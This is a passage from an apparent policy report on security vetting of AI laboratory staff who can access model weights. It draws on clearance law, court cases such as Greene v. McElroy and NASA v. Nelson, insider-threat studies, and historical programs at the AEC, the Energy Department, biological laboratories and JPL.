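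Even then, the employee can't see Top Secret material, intelligence, or anything the government hasn't cleared for release to their country. The 48 will therefore almost certainly all be citizens, whatever the makeup of the research staff. The Institute for Law & AI points out that clearance rules exclude a significant share of the AI experts working in America, and that the standards on past drug use may deter others, particularly in Silicon Valley.

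### A company in two parts

A company with a facility clearance still needs a separate approval and a secure space to store classified material, and getting them takes 12 to 18 months. It can avoid building the space by sending its cleared staff to work at a government site or another contractor's cleared premises. It then needs only what the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls a non-possessing clearance. About 5,000 facilities, or 40% of those in the program, hold no classified material on site, according to Jones.

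Cleared engineers can't discuss classified details with colleagues who lack clearances, including their own managers, wherever they work. So the laboratory would need a cleared manager to assess their work. It might have to move an expert off the project because she isn't a citizen, and it would have to find new work for anyone who didn't get a clearance.

Uncleared staff train the model on the laboratory's ordinary systems, and cleared staff then install a copy on the classified network. Under the Pentagon contract, only cleared people can reach that copy. This leaves a gap, because the original has nearly the same weights and remains accessible to staff whom the government has never investigated.

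### Microsoft's digital escorts

Few public accounts describe how a commercial technology company reorganized itself for classified work, perhaps partly because the regulation forbids companies from advertising their facility clearances. Microsoft's work for the Pentagon is better documented and shows what can go wrong when a global company keeps its existing engineers and relies on cleared staff to supervise them.

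In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data. The engineers didn't have direct access, so they passed instructions to "digital escorts", American citizens with clearances, who entered the commands for them. Many of the escorts knew far less about the software than the engineers did and couldn't tell whether a command was harmful.

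Within days, Microsoft said it had stopped using teams in China for this work. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon had sent the company a letter of concern and opened its own investigation, and would require an outside audit. In December, Congress banned people in China and other adversary countries from working on the Pentagon's cloud systems.

The escorts' clearances were evidence of loyalty but not of skill, so a malicious command could have got through even if every escort was trustworthy. The escort and two-person rules in the SL5 standard have a similar weakness, because the second person's approval adds very little if they can't follow what the first is doing. An AI company should choose escorts and approvers who both pass the vetting and understand the work.

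### Why the model fits AI companies poorly

GAO describes the purpose of the facility clearance system as protecting classified information that agencies release to contractors. A laboratory owns its model weights, and the government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. If the laboratory's only secret is its own model, it has no classified information for a clearance to protect.

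The penalties also matter mainly to companies that depend on classified work. If a contractor can't or won't protect classified information, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which blocks new classified contracts, or revoke it. Either would badly hurt a company that makes only missiles, but a laboratory that earns most of its money from ordinary customers could give up classified work. DCSA rarely takes either step. It invalidated 24 clearances in fiscal year 2025 and revoked none, according to Jones.

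A clearance also doesn't guarantee good security. GAO found that DCSA recorded 815 security violations at contractors in the same year. These include accidents, such as someone putting classified information on an unclassified system, so the total is a poor measure of theft. DCSA also has limited capacity to check on the companies it clears. According to Jones, it reaches only about 49% of the 9,370 facilities that need an annual assessment.

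Some parts of the system would still be useful to a laboratory with no government contract. The laboratory could trace its owners, make one executive responsible for the security of its model weights, and have its board formally exclude directors and investors who don't need access to the weights. None of this requires a sponsor or an investigator. Excluding directors takes especially little effort, and it covers powerful people whom a vetting program for researchers could easily miss.

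### Proposals to adapt clearances

Gekker and colleagues recommend that agencies share classified warnings about foreign spies with AI companies, and this is the proposal that best fits existing law. The companies would then have a real need for classified access, so an agency could sponsor them for a facility clearance. But perhaps only a dozen security staff and executives at each laboratory would need personal clearances, so the researchers would still be unvetted.

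The Institute for Law & AI proposes a reserve corps of outside experts who already hold clearances, so that the government could call on them within days if AI caused a national security crisis. It also suggests faster procedures, more interim clearances, and a shorter look-back period for drug use. The reserve would probably recruit from the big laboratories, so some of their researchers would be vetted. But the government would choose them for their usefulness in a crisis, and might clear a specialist in biological weapons but not the engineer who manages the model weights.

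The adapted vetting on Gekker and colleagues' agenda is more ambitious because the government would investigate people based on what they can do with a model, even if they never see a classified document. This would close the gap that facility clearances leave, and the number of cases would be manageable. If five companies each put forward 300 people, the 1,500 cases would equal about an eighth of the adjudication backlog that DCSA reported in March.

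Citizenship would be a much bigger obstacle. Of the laboratory's 60 weight custodians, 20 are on work visas. If another ten hold green cards, a program that followed the clearance rules on citizenship would exclude half of the people who most need vetting. The laboratory would then have to replace them or leave them unvetted, and neither would make sense for a program meant to protect the weights.

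An adapted program would therefore need its own way to check foreign staff. Under the rule for NATO secrets, a contractor's employee from another NATO country can get access if their own government certifies their clearance. A similar arrangement could cover British or Canadian engineers. It wouldn't work for a Chinese engineer, because the US government couldn't rely on the Chinese government's certification, so the company would still have to do the vetting itself.

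## When an employee refuses or does not pass

A company that vets its own staff will eventually have a researcher who refuses to fill in the form or whose answers worry the adjudicator. It has five main options, none of which erases what the person already knows. This matters more for training methods than for model weights. Nobody can memorize a set of weights, so cutting off access protects them unless the person has already made a copy, but a researcher who leaves still knows the training methods and can explain them in a conversation.

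| Outcome | What it does for security | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance with conditions | Adds checks, such as closer monitoring | The person still reaches the material |
| Lower access tier | Stops new access to the most sensitive material | Close colleagues may still discuss it |
| Reassignment | Also moves the person away from those colleagues | The person may resent the move |
| Paid leave | Stops all access while the company investigates | It can't last, and the person may use the time to find another employer |
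| Dismissal | Ends access for good | The company loses sight of someone with knowledge and a grievance |

Dismissal is the right response to evidence of theft, but when an employee merely refuses vetting, moving them to a lower access tier is usually enough. Refusal is weak evidence of bad intent, because a loyal researcher may object to questions about her family and a spy has good reason to fill in the form and lie.

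### How the government weighs a finding

Thiergart and colleagues leave the SL5 standard's adjudication criteria to a separate document, so the best public model is the government's. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4, set out 13 guidelines that every federal agency must use. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology.

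Each guideline explains a concern, then lists facts that raise it and facts that reduce it. The adjudicator doesn't add up points. Under the "whole-person" approach, they consider all the reliable information, good and bad, and decide whether the person is "an acceptable security risk", in the words of DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021). Nine factors guide the judgment:

- how serious the conduct was
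- the circumstances
- how often it happened and how recently
- the person's age at the time
- whether they took part voluntarily
- whether they have changed
- their motive
- whether someone could use the conduct to pressure them
- how likely it is to happen again

The Security Executive Agent adds questions for people who already hold a clearance, and these suit incumbents well. The adjudicator considers whether the person reported the problem voluntarily, answered truthfully, sought help, resolved the problem and changed their behavior, and whether to suspend access until the case is over. Instead of a clean pass or a refusal, the adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning, or with conditions such as extra monitoring, limits on access, regular financial statements or counseling.

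A person who refuses to cooperate without reasonable cause normally loses their clearance. One accepted excuse is that they followed a lawyer's advice and then cooperated fully once they understood the requirement.

If any doubt remains, the adjudicator must decide against the person. An AI company shouldn't apply that rule to all its staff, because most people a check flags are innocent, so the rule would mainly remove loyal researchers. The rule is easier to justify for the few people who can copy model weights, provided the company has other work for them.

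### Two invented incumbents

Daniel and Lijuan are US citizens who have fine-tuned models at the same laboratory for five years. For two of those years, Daniel has earned $5,000 a month advising a trading company in Singapore. His contract requires him to disclose outside work, but he never has, and he leaves the job off the new vetting questionnaire. An investigator finds his name on the company's website.

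His case raises concerns under four guidelines. Paid work for a foreign organization is an outside activity, and the client could gain influence over him. Unexplained money is a financial concern, although a legal source would resolve it. Personal conduct is the most serious concern, because he broke a written commitment to his employer and gave a false answer on the form. He could still help his case by giving up the outside work, but correcting the false answer counts in his favor only if he does it before anyone confronts him.

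The laboratory should suspend Daniel's sensitive access while it finds out what he gave the client. If he gave only general advice, moving him to a lower access tier with a chance of return might be enough. If he gave away code, the laboratory should dismiss him.

SEAD 4 counts failure to disclose an outside activity against someone only if a rule required disclosure. A company that never asked about side jobs therefore can't fairly accuse existing staff of hiding them. It would do well to give everyone a few weeks to declare old arrangements and to promise that no one will lose their job just for declaring one, though the promise shouldn't cover theft.

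Lijuan was born in Nanjing, where her parents and brother still live. Her brother is an engineer at a state-owned telephone company. She phones her parents every week, and she lists all of this on the form. Only the foreign influence guideline clearly applies. Contact with relatives abroad counts against her if it creates a heightened risk of pressure, and the adjudicator has to consider whether the country is known to target Americans for sensitive information. Her brother's employer makes her case harder, and she can't say that her contact with her family is casual and infrequent. Her deep ties to the United States and her openness count in her favor.

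A government adjudicator could decide either way, and the rule about doubt would count against her. The laboratory should probably clear her. She would work under the same two-person approval as everyone in her tier and, like everyone else, would have to report any pressure on her family. Removing her because of her relatives would also invite a claim of national-origin discrimination. Daniel is the greater risk because he has already deceived his employer about a foreign client.

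### An executive who could not see the evidence

Either employee might think the adjudicator was wrong and want to answer the evidence. William Greene spent years trying to do that. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), he joined the Engineering and Research Corporation (ERCO) in 1937 as a junior engineer and draftsman and rose to general manager. He helped develop a flight simulator and a rocket launcher for the Navy, and received three security clearances in 1949 and 1950.

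In late 1951, a military board revoked Greene's clearance. It accused him of associating with Communists between 1943 and 1947, visiting Russian embassy officials and attending a dinner held by an alleged Communist front. He answered that the suspect friends were his ex-wife's and that he had gone to the embassy to sell ERCO's products. ERCO executives confirmed the reason for the embassy visits. An appeal board heard him in January 1952 and cleared him for Secret work six days later.

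The Defense Department then abolished that board, and in April 1953 the Navy secretary barred Greene again without a hearing. ERCO's security rules required it to exclude him from classified work but not to dismiss him. ERCO had no other work for a man in his position, so it let him go. He became a draftsman at an architectural firm, and his salary fell from $18,000 to $4,400.

Greene got another hearing a year later and lost. The board relied on confidential reports that he never saw. Members of such boards normally didn't meet the informants or question the investigators who had interviewed them. Greene's board asked his witnesses whether his ex-wife received guests in overalls. The final decision came in March 1956, almost three years after he lost his job.

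The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene on the narrow ground that neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorized a program in which people could lose their jobs without being allowed to confront and question their accusers. The justices did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a program. But they restated the old principle that when the government seriously harms someone on the basis of disputed facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. By 1964, Greene no longer needed or wanted a clearance, but the Court held that year that the government owed him compensation for his lost pay.

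### What contractors' employees can challenge now

President Eisenhower responded to the ruling with an order that gave contractors' employees a real hearing. Under the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10865* (1960), the government must normally give a person written reasons, as detailed as national security permits, before it finally denies or revokes access. The person can reply in writing, appear in person with a lawyer, present evidence and question witnesses against them. The final decision must state a finding on each allegation and doesn't count as a judgment on the person's loyalty.

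The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears contractors' cases, publishes an amended version of *Executive Order 10865*. Agencies must now hand over their unclassified evidence within 30 days, but most do so only if the person asks, according to ClearanceJobs. Many people who represent themselves don't know to ask or ask incorrectly.

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) makes it much harder to get someone outside the security system to reconsider the decision. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine repair base in Washington State. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Navy gave him limited duties and kept him off the submarines while it investigated him. It then refused him a clearance because of past drinking problems and convictions, two of which he had left off his application. Every job at the base was sensitive, so he couldn't transfer. The Navy removed him from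 his job before an internal appeals board had ruled on his clearance.

The Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees, can't second-guess an agency's refusal of a clearance. The Board can check only whether the agency refused the clearance, whether the job required one, whether the agency followed the procedures and whether a transfer was feasible. The justices reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about future behavior and that nobody has a right to one. They added that an agency may refuse one for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country, which would be Lijuan's position.

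Courts have since used *Egan* to avoid reviewing the merits of most clearance decisions. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, points out that the case was about what Congress meant in one statute, but that officials often cite it to support claims of much broader presidential powers.

Neither the order nor *Egan* covers a company's private vetting of people who do no classified work. A researcher who fails that vetting has no right to the hearing that a missile engineer gets. But if she claims discrimination, she can ask a court to examine the company's reasons, and the company can't use *Egan* to block that review. A company that wants a fair appeal process has to design its own.

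### An appeal process for a private company

The delays that Greene and Egan faced suggest what to avoid. A company could run an appeal in about a month:

1. On day 1, after any legally required notice, the company suspends the researcher's sensitive access and tells her so in writing. Her salary and share vesting continue.
2. By day 5, it gives her specific reasons and the evidence it can disclose.
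3. By day 15, she replies, with a lawyer's help if she wants it.
4. By day 25, a reviewer hears her and questions the investigator.
5. By day 30, the reviewer issues a written finding on each allegation.

The exact dates matter less than having a deadline. If the company misses it, the researcher should stay on full pay and the case should go to the board of directors. Her access to model weights shouldn't return automatically, because the delay doesn't reduce the risk of giving her access.

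The reviewer should be independent of the security team and the researcher's reporting line. A security chief may not want to overturn a subordinate's decision, and a manager may want to keep a star or get rid of a critic. An outside lawyer or an independent director could do the job, with authority to restore access. Independence matters particularly if the researcher has publicly criticized the company's safety practices, since her colleagues may suspect that vetting was a pretext.

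The appeals caseload should be small, since only people still under suspicion after a deeper investigation would need to appeal. In the earlier example of 3,000 staff, most of those people were innocent.

### Evidence the company can't disclose

Sometimes a company can't show the researcher all the evidence, for example because a colleague spoke in confidence or an intelligence agency passed on a warning. In Greene's case, the government argued that informants would stop talking if it named them. That would be a real loss, but secrecy also protects informants who are mistaken or malicious.

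Under the compromise in Executive Order 10865, the person gets a summary of the secret evidence, as detailed as security allows, and the decision-maker takes into account that the person couldn't question the source. Only the department head can then decide against the person, after personally reviewing the case. In extreme cases, the department head can skip the whole procedure, but can't delegate that power.

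A company could adapt all three. It could tell Daniel that a source reports payments from a Singapore firm, without naming the source, and let the chief executive decide any dismissal. It should also look for public evidence of the same fact, such as the trading company's website, and rely on that instead. If the evidence is a classified warning, the reviewer may need a clearance to read it.

The hardest case is when an agency tells the company only that it has a concern, because neither the researcher nor the reviewer can test that claim. The less of the evidence the researcher can see, the milder the consequence should be, so the company might move her to a lower tier at the same pay but shouldn't dismiss her. If the agency considers her dangerous, it can investigate her itself.

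### Theft and sabotage around a departure

A fair appeal gives the employee warning, and an employee who expects to leave may steal intellectual property first. The best-known evidence comes from CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT's *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, Hanley and Mundie, 2012) examined 48 cases of such theft by insiders. Well over half of the thieves took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving, whether they resigned or lost their jobs. Linwei Ding fits the pattern only partly, because he took most of the files he stole from Google many months before he resigned.

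Sabotage often comes after the person has left. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski et al., 2005), a joint project of CERT and the US Secret Service, covers 49 attacks on American organizations between 1996 and 2002. Former employees and contractors carried out 59% of them. Of these former workers, 48% had been fired, 38% had resigned and 7% had been laid off. A bad event at work triggered most of the attacks. At one defense manufacturer, a system administrator planted hidden code that deleted the only copy of the company's critical software after he was fired. The damage exceeded $10 million, and the company laid off about 80 people.

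These figures don't show how many departing employees steal or destroy things, because the researchers studied only people who did. Keeney and colleagues found their cases through public reports and Secret Service files. Schneier, in *Insider Threats*, objects that such a sample includes only attacks that someone noticed, and that disruption is much easier to notice than theft. None of the findings concerns people who failed vetting, but losing access to one's life's work is the kind of event that preceded many of these attacks.

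### Timing the meeting and the loss of access

The laboratory should tell an employee that he is losing his access and disable his account in the same hour. If it tells him on Monday but leaves the account active until Friday, he has four days to copy whatever he likes. Disabling the account on Monday without explaining until Friday gives him that time to guess why and look for another way in.

Cutting off one account isn't enough. PropertyCasualty360 (2005) reported that only 43% of the saboteurs had authorized access when they attacked. Many others used compromised or shared accounts, or secret ones they had created earlier. One laid-off developer got back in three weeks later with a former coworker's password, and again about six weeks after that. While a manager talks to Daniel, the technical staff should end his open sessions, disable his badge and remote access, cancel his cloud credentials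 and change any passwords he shared.

The employee's colleagues also need to know that he is no longer allowed in, though not why. GRF CPAs (2018) describe a cancer research project that dismissed a worker and canceled his door card at once. When he came back that evening, a colleague who assumed the card was faulty let him in, and the dismissed worker deleted 18 months of data.

This takes coordination between departments that may rarely talk to each other. Hanley and Montelibano (2011), in *Insider Threat Control*, note that security staff can't always learn from personnel systems who is leaving. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies keep at least 30 days of computer logs and check them for large downloads, emails to competitors and files sent to personal accounts. Daniel's company can review his logs before the meeting. If the law requires it to send him a copy of a report before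 cutting his access, it should set up two-person approval and download limits before sending the copy.

An employee who intends to refuse vetting knows from the day the company announces the program that they will lose access. If the company gives staff 60 days to complete the questionnaire, 30 days of logs won't reach back to the announcement when the deadline arrives. The company should keep at least 90 days of logs and apply the same log checks to everyone who is about to lose access, so that it doesn't single out people for objecting.

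## Research workforces that were vetted after hiring

The US government has several times imposed new checks on scientists who were already at work. The public record of these programs usually shows who had to be checked, less often how many people the government refused, and almost never how many left in protest. The government ran or ordered all of these programs, so it had powers that a private employer such as an AI company lacks.

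### The Atomic Energy Commission, from 1947

At the end of 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over the atomic bomb program from the Army's Manhattan Engineer District. It inherited laboratories at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and elsewhere, and their staff. The Army had cleared those who handled secrets, but in a hurry. Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield*, a history of the Commission, that the wartime government had no uniform rules for security investigations and left the criteria to individual commanders.

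The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people with access to restricted data, the legal term for secrets about atomic weapons and materials. The National Archives' *Classification 116* explains that the requirement extended to contractors' employees. This mattered because only 4,133 of the 41,513 people in the program in May 1947 were on the Atomic Energy Commission's own payroll.

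Congress let staff whom the Army had cleared keep their access until the new investigations were complete. Without that provision, the laboratories would have had to stop work. By July 1947 the FBI had reinvestigated some 1,500 existing staff and investigated about 6,500 applicants, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947). The commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948) states that the FBI had completed more than 40,000 full background investigations by February 1948. That total, which doesn't separate existing staff from applicants, implies a pace of about 5,000 investigations a month, which no private company could match.

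#### How many people had a problem

Very few of the investigations turned up anything worrying. Two lawyers, Archibald Alexander and Robert Finley, reviewed the Commission's procedures in mid-1947. They expected it to process 74,000 clearances that year and to find derogatory information in about 250 cases, or roughly one in 300. They also examined its handling of 67 such cases and concluded that it had done "substantial justice". Even so, when the reinvestigations had already been under way for months, they urged the Commission to write precise standards and let people answer the allegations against them.

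Congressional investigators were harsher about Clinton Laboratories, the research center at Oak Ridge. They thought that about 15 of its employees should lose their jobs for security reasons. Hewlett and Duncan don't record how many did.

Better figures survive from one of the Commission's regional offices, which had review panels in New Mexico and California. In the three years to June 1953, the office requested about 32,000 investigations and held up an estimated 700 cases for closer review. Of these, 56 went to a formal hearing. The Commission cleared 28 of those people and refused 18, and the other cases were dropped or undecided. These figures mix applicants with existing staff and don't show how many of the roughly 640 others gave up before a hearing.

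Many people may have given up before their vetting was finished. Wulf (1976), in *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*, gives figures for the separate loyalty program that covered the whole federal civil service from 1947 to 1953. The government removed or refused 560 people on loyalty grounds, while 6,828 cases ended because applicants withdrew. Some of those applicants probably found other jobs, but a program's refusal figures can still badly understate how many people it keeps out.

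#### What the process did to people

David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, disliked judging his own staff. He thought refusing a physicist a clearance was much like giving him a police record without a trial. One employee at Brookhaven, the Commission's laboratory on Long Island, was suspended for four months while waiting for a decision.

Robert Vought, a scientist whose clearance came into question, got a hearing in 1948. In February 1949 the Commission's security director wrote to him that employing him on classified work would not have endangered the country. By then Vought had taken a job elsewhere. Wang (2016), in *A State of Rumor*, notes that in later years he wouldn't have had a hearing, because his new job would have made the question moot. An employee who leaves during a long review can therefore lose the chance to clear their name.

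In February 1947 J. Parnell Thomas, a congressman who wanted to return the program to the Army, visited Oak Ridge with an investigator from the House Un-American Activities Committee. He obtained information from the investigation files of employees whom the Commission was having difficulty clearing, and used the visit as the basis for a magazine article claiming that Clinton Laboratories was full of suspected Communists. The Commission then tightened its rules on congressional visits.

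The Commission did not set up a review board for appeals until the winter of 1947–48, when it appointed one under Owen Roberts, a retired Supreme Court justice. After William Greene won his case in 1959, the Commission became the first federal agency to give employees and applicants a right to confront their accusers, with a few exceptions, according to Wulf.

Prominent scientists could be cleared publicly. Edward Condon, a physicist who ran the National Bureau of Standards, had to be reinvestigated because he also did atomic energy work. Physics Today's *Condon cleared* (1948) reported that in July 1948 all five members of the Atomic Energy Commission stated that they had "no question whatever" about his loyalty. But a favorable decision was not always final. The Commission reviewed J. Robert Oppenheimer's file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance, then took it away in 1954, relying heavily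 on associations it had known about in 1947. By 1954 he had also made enemies by opposing a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Wulf cites the case as an example of officials using a security hearing to settle an argument about policy.

#### What the reinvestigation could not find

The reinvestigations came after the best-known spies had left. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, but they were gone by the end of 1946, so a review limited to current staff would not have covered them. An AI company that starts vetting now, and vets only its current staff, would also miss researchers who have already resigned.

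The Commission learned of one theft in 1947 through a tip to the FBI rather than through vetting. Two Army sergeants had taken secret weapon documents from Los Alamos as souvenirs in March 1946. A check of the files showed that the papers were missing only after the tip came in, more than a year later. The Army had never kept a complete inventory of its classified documents, so the Commission had no reliable way to tell what else was gone.

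### Polygraphs at the Energy Department laboratories, from 1999

The Energy Department inherited the Commission's laboratories. By the 1990s their weapons scientists held clearances and went through regular reinvestigations, so the polygraph tests introduced in 1999 were an extra check on people the government already trusted.

The tests followed the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American who had worked at Los Alamos since 1978. Investigators suspected him of giving China the design of a nuclear warhead. He passed a polygraph in December 1998, but the FBI disputed the result and concluded that he had failed another in February 1999. The laboratory dismissed him in March. Investigators then found that he had copied large amounts of weapons software to unsecured computers and portable tapes, mostly years earlier. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in jail,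 mostly in solitary confinement. He then pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts in September 2000, and the judge apologized to him.

The case was weak support for polygraph testing, since two tests two months apart had produced opposite results and neither revealed the copying. The Energy Department nevertheless issued a rule in December 1999 requiring polygraphs for people in certain sensitive jobs. Congress expanded the program the following year, and by 2003 it potentially covered more than 20,000 people, including many who had worked at the laboratories for decades.

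Under the rule, the department would deny an incumbent who refused a test access to the work that required it, and their employer could move them to other duties. Managers were not supposed to record the refusal in the person's personnel file, and they could not take action against someone solely because of a failed test. These protections were better than those in many private contracts, but a weapons designer who lost access to weapons work could no longer do most of their job.

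#### Resistance and morale

Scientists criticized the plan for polygraph screening at public hearings in 1999, before the rule was final. A group of senior scientists at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, reviewed the research and argued that screening would wrongly implicate loyal staff without reliably finding spies. Their objection had unusual weight because they had long records of handling secrets and accepted background investigations. A few years later, the National Research Council reached much the same conclusion about accuracy and warned that the tests could cause the laboratories to lose skilled staff.

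Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress, reviewed security at Los Alamos in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000) and described serious damage to morale and productivity. They blamed the Wen Ho Lee affair, a wildfire that had forced the town to evacuate, and an investigation into two missing hard drives. Polygraph testing was introduced during the same period, so nobody can say how much of the damage it caused.

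The program's effect on recruitment is also hard to isolate. In 2000 two groups of Asian American academics urged Asian and Asian American scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories. They were mainly protesting Lee's treatment and what they saw as racial profiling, though a new screening program can't have reassured anyone who shared their concern. There seems to be no public count of scientists who refused the test, failed it or resigned because of it.

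#### The retreat

In 2003 the department first proposed to keep the program largely as it was, despite the National Research Council's findings. Senators objected, and that September the deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, said the department would cut the number of people covered to about 4,500. In 2006 it dropped routine screening, which brought its policy close to the one its scientists had wanted in 1999.

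### Biological laboratories, from 2002

After someone mailed letters containing anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress turned its attention to the people who worked with dangerous microbes. Many were university researchers who had never needed a clearance. In this respect, they are more like AI researchers than the weapons scientists are.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people from possessing "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on an official list. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 required laboratories to register and the FBI to check everyone with access. This check, called a security risk assessment, is much narrower than a clearance investigation. The researcher submits a form and fingerprints, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other databases. It doesn't interview neighbors or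 assess the researcher's character.

Most of the grounds for refusal are matters of record:

- a conviction or pending charge for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- being a fugitive or an unlawful drug user
- commitment to a mental institution
- a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces
- being in the country illegally
- citizenship of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent resident

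The FBI can also identify people it reasonably suspects of links to terrorism or of working for a foreign power. For most applicants, though, no adjudicator has to judge whether a debt or a relative abroad makes them a risk, so the checks are relatively quick and predictable. The citizenship ground is blunt, because an Iranian scientist on a visa fails it however good her record is, but passes it once she has a green card.

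The program took effect in February 2003, and laboratories had until November to comply fully. The FBI couldn't finish its checks in time, so days before the deadline the government allowed laboratories and researchers who had already applied to continue provisionally, much as Congress had allowed the wartime atomic staff to do. Anyone the FBI turned down could appeal in writing.

Roughly 10,000 people have held approval at any one time, and the refusal rate has been around 1% or less. That rate leaves out people who never applied because they knew they would fail, as well as researchers at some laboratories that destroyed their samples or gave them away instead of registering.

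#### The scientist who passed

The FBI concluded in 2008 that the anthrax mailer was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick since 1980. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker passed the checks created in response to the attacks and kept working at the laboratory for years.

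Ivins had no criminal record for the FBI to find. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts reported that his psychiatric history should have kept him from getting access. The government responded by requiring laboratories, from 2013, to assess the suitability of staff who work with the most dangerous agents and to keep assessing them. Other researchers on the list still get only the database check.

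#### The effect on research

Of these cases, only the biological program has a careful quantitative study of its effect on research. Dias and colleagues (2010), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared published work on two listed organisms, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after the laws. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common unlisted bacterium, as a comparison.

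The field grew after 2002, with more papers each year, more researchers writing them, and more institutions working together. International collaboration grew for Ebola but declined for anthrax research that didn't use live, dangerous bacteria. The researchers who studied these trends had expected a few registered institutions to become gatekeepers for everyone else, but they found no sign of that.

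The study did find that author turnover rose among researchers who studied the listed organisms, but not among those who studied *Klebsiella*. It also found that each paper on the listed organisms took two to five times as much federal funding as before.

The vetting doesn't account for all of that increase. The laws also required locks, inventories, inspections and paperwork, and Congress sharply increased biodefense funding at the same time. Newly funded laboratories need several years to produce papers, and much of the money paid for equipment and buildings. The turnover finding is more relevant to vetting, but the study can't show whether an author who stopped publishing on anthrax had failed a check, objected to the rules, lost a grant or finished a doctorate.

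### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, from 2007

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California builds and operates robotic spacecraft. NASA owns it, but its roughly 5,000 staff work for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), which runs it under contract. Many had worked there for decades without a government background check, because they did no classified work.

In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered a common identity badge for federal employees and contractors. The government decided that everyone who needed long-term access to its buildings would also need a background check, whatever their job. Caltech opposed the change, but NASA used its power to alter its contract with Caltech without the university's agreement. Staff had until October 27, 2007 to complete the process. Caltech announced it would treat anyone who didn't get a badge as having resigned.

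The check was the lightest the government uses. Employees filled in a short questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had used illegal drugs in the past year and, if so, whether they had received treatment or counseling. The government then sent a form to their former employers, landlords and references. These people were asked whether they had any reason to doubt the employee's honesty or knew anything adverse about the employee's finances, drinking, mental stability or behavior.

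Twenty-eight employees sued in August 2007. The lead plaintiff, Robert Nelson, was a scientist on the Cassini mission to Saturn. None of them worked with classified information, and NASA rated nearly all their jobs as low risk. They argued that the drug-treatment question and the open-ended questions to references violated a constitutional right to keep personal information private. A trial judge ruled against them, but in October, weeks before the deadline, a federal appeals court blocked the checks while it considered the case. It later ruled largely in their favor.

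#### What the Supreme Court decided and avoided

In January 2011 the Supreme Court ruled for NASA without dissent in *NASA v. Nelson*. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the government has more freedom when it manages its own workforce than when it regulates the public, including when it manages contractors' staff who do much the same work as civil servants. He found the questions reasonable and noted that many private employers ask similar ones. The government didn't have to prove that each question was necessary or that its method was the least intrusive. He also relied on the Privacy Act, a federal law that limits how agencies can disclose the answers.

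The Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects the privacy of personal information, and held that these questions wouldn't violate that right. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but would have held that no such right exists.

The Court also said little about how NASA would use the answers. The employees had found a chart of possible grounds for unsuitability that included some sexual conduct. The appeals court thought it was too early to rule on those criteria because NASA hadn't yet rejected anyone under them. The government then told the justices that NASA would not use the chart. An employee who lost a badge for a doubtful reason would therefore have had to bring a new case.

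The ruling is of limited use to private AI companies, because California's right to privacy still applies to them and the Privacy Act does not cover their files. The JPL employees had reason to worry about their files. In October 2012 a thief stole a NASA laptop from a parked car, and its unencrypted files held personal information about at least 10,000 people.

There seems to be no public count of JPL staff who failed the check or left because of it. The dispute mainly shows how long a small group can delay vetting, since 28 people, about half of 1% of the staff, held up a very mild check for more than three years. Delaying it might have been harder if NASA had started with the few jobs where a dishonest employee could do real damage.

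### Airport screeners, from 2001

Airport security has little in common with research, but it is a case in which the government replaced a check on individuals with a rule about citizenship. Until November 2001, private companies employed most airport screeners, and permanent residents could do the job. That month, Congress made most screeners federal employees and required them all to be US citizens.

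The citizenship rule affected a large share of screeners in the San Francisco area, where most of the screening workforce were immigrants, many of them from the Philippines. Estimates at the time put the share of noncitizens at San Francisco International Airport at about four in five. However long or well they had served, they could qualify only by becoming citizens within the year before the new system took over. San Francisco was one of five airports that kept private screeners under a pilot program, but the citizenship rule applied there too.

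Critics pointed out that permanent residents could still serve in the National Guard units patrolling airports with rifles. A group of screeners sued, and a federal judge in Los Angeles ruled in their favor in November 2002. Days later Congress changed the law to admit US nationals who aren't citizens, mainly people from American Samoa, which helped almost none of the screeners who had lost their jobs. An appeals court then set the judge's order aside.

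The government could replace these screeners because it could train new ones in weeks. An AI laboratory that lost a similar share of its researchers would take much longer to rebuild its teams.

### The dispute over foreign scientists at national laboratories

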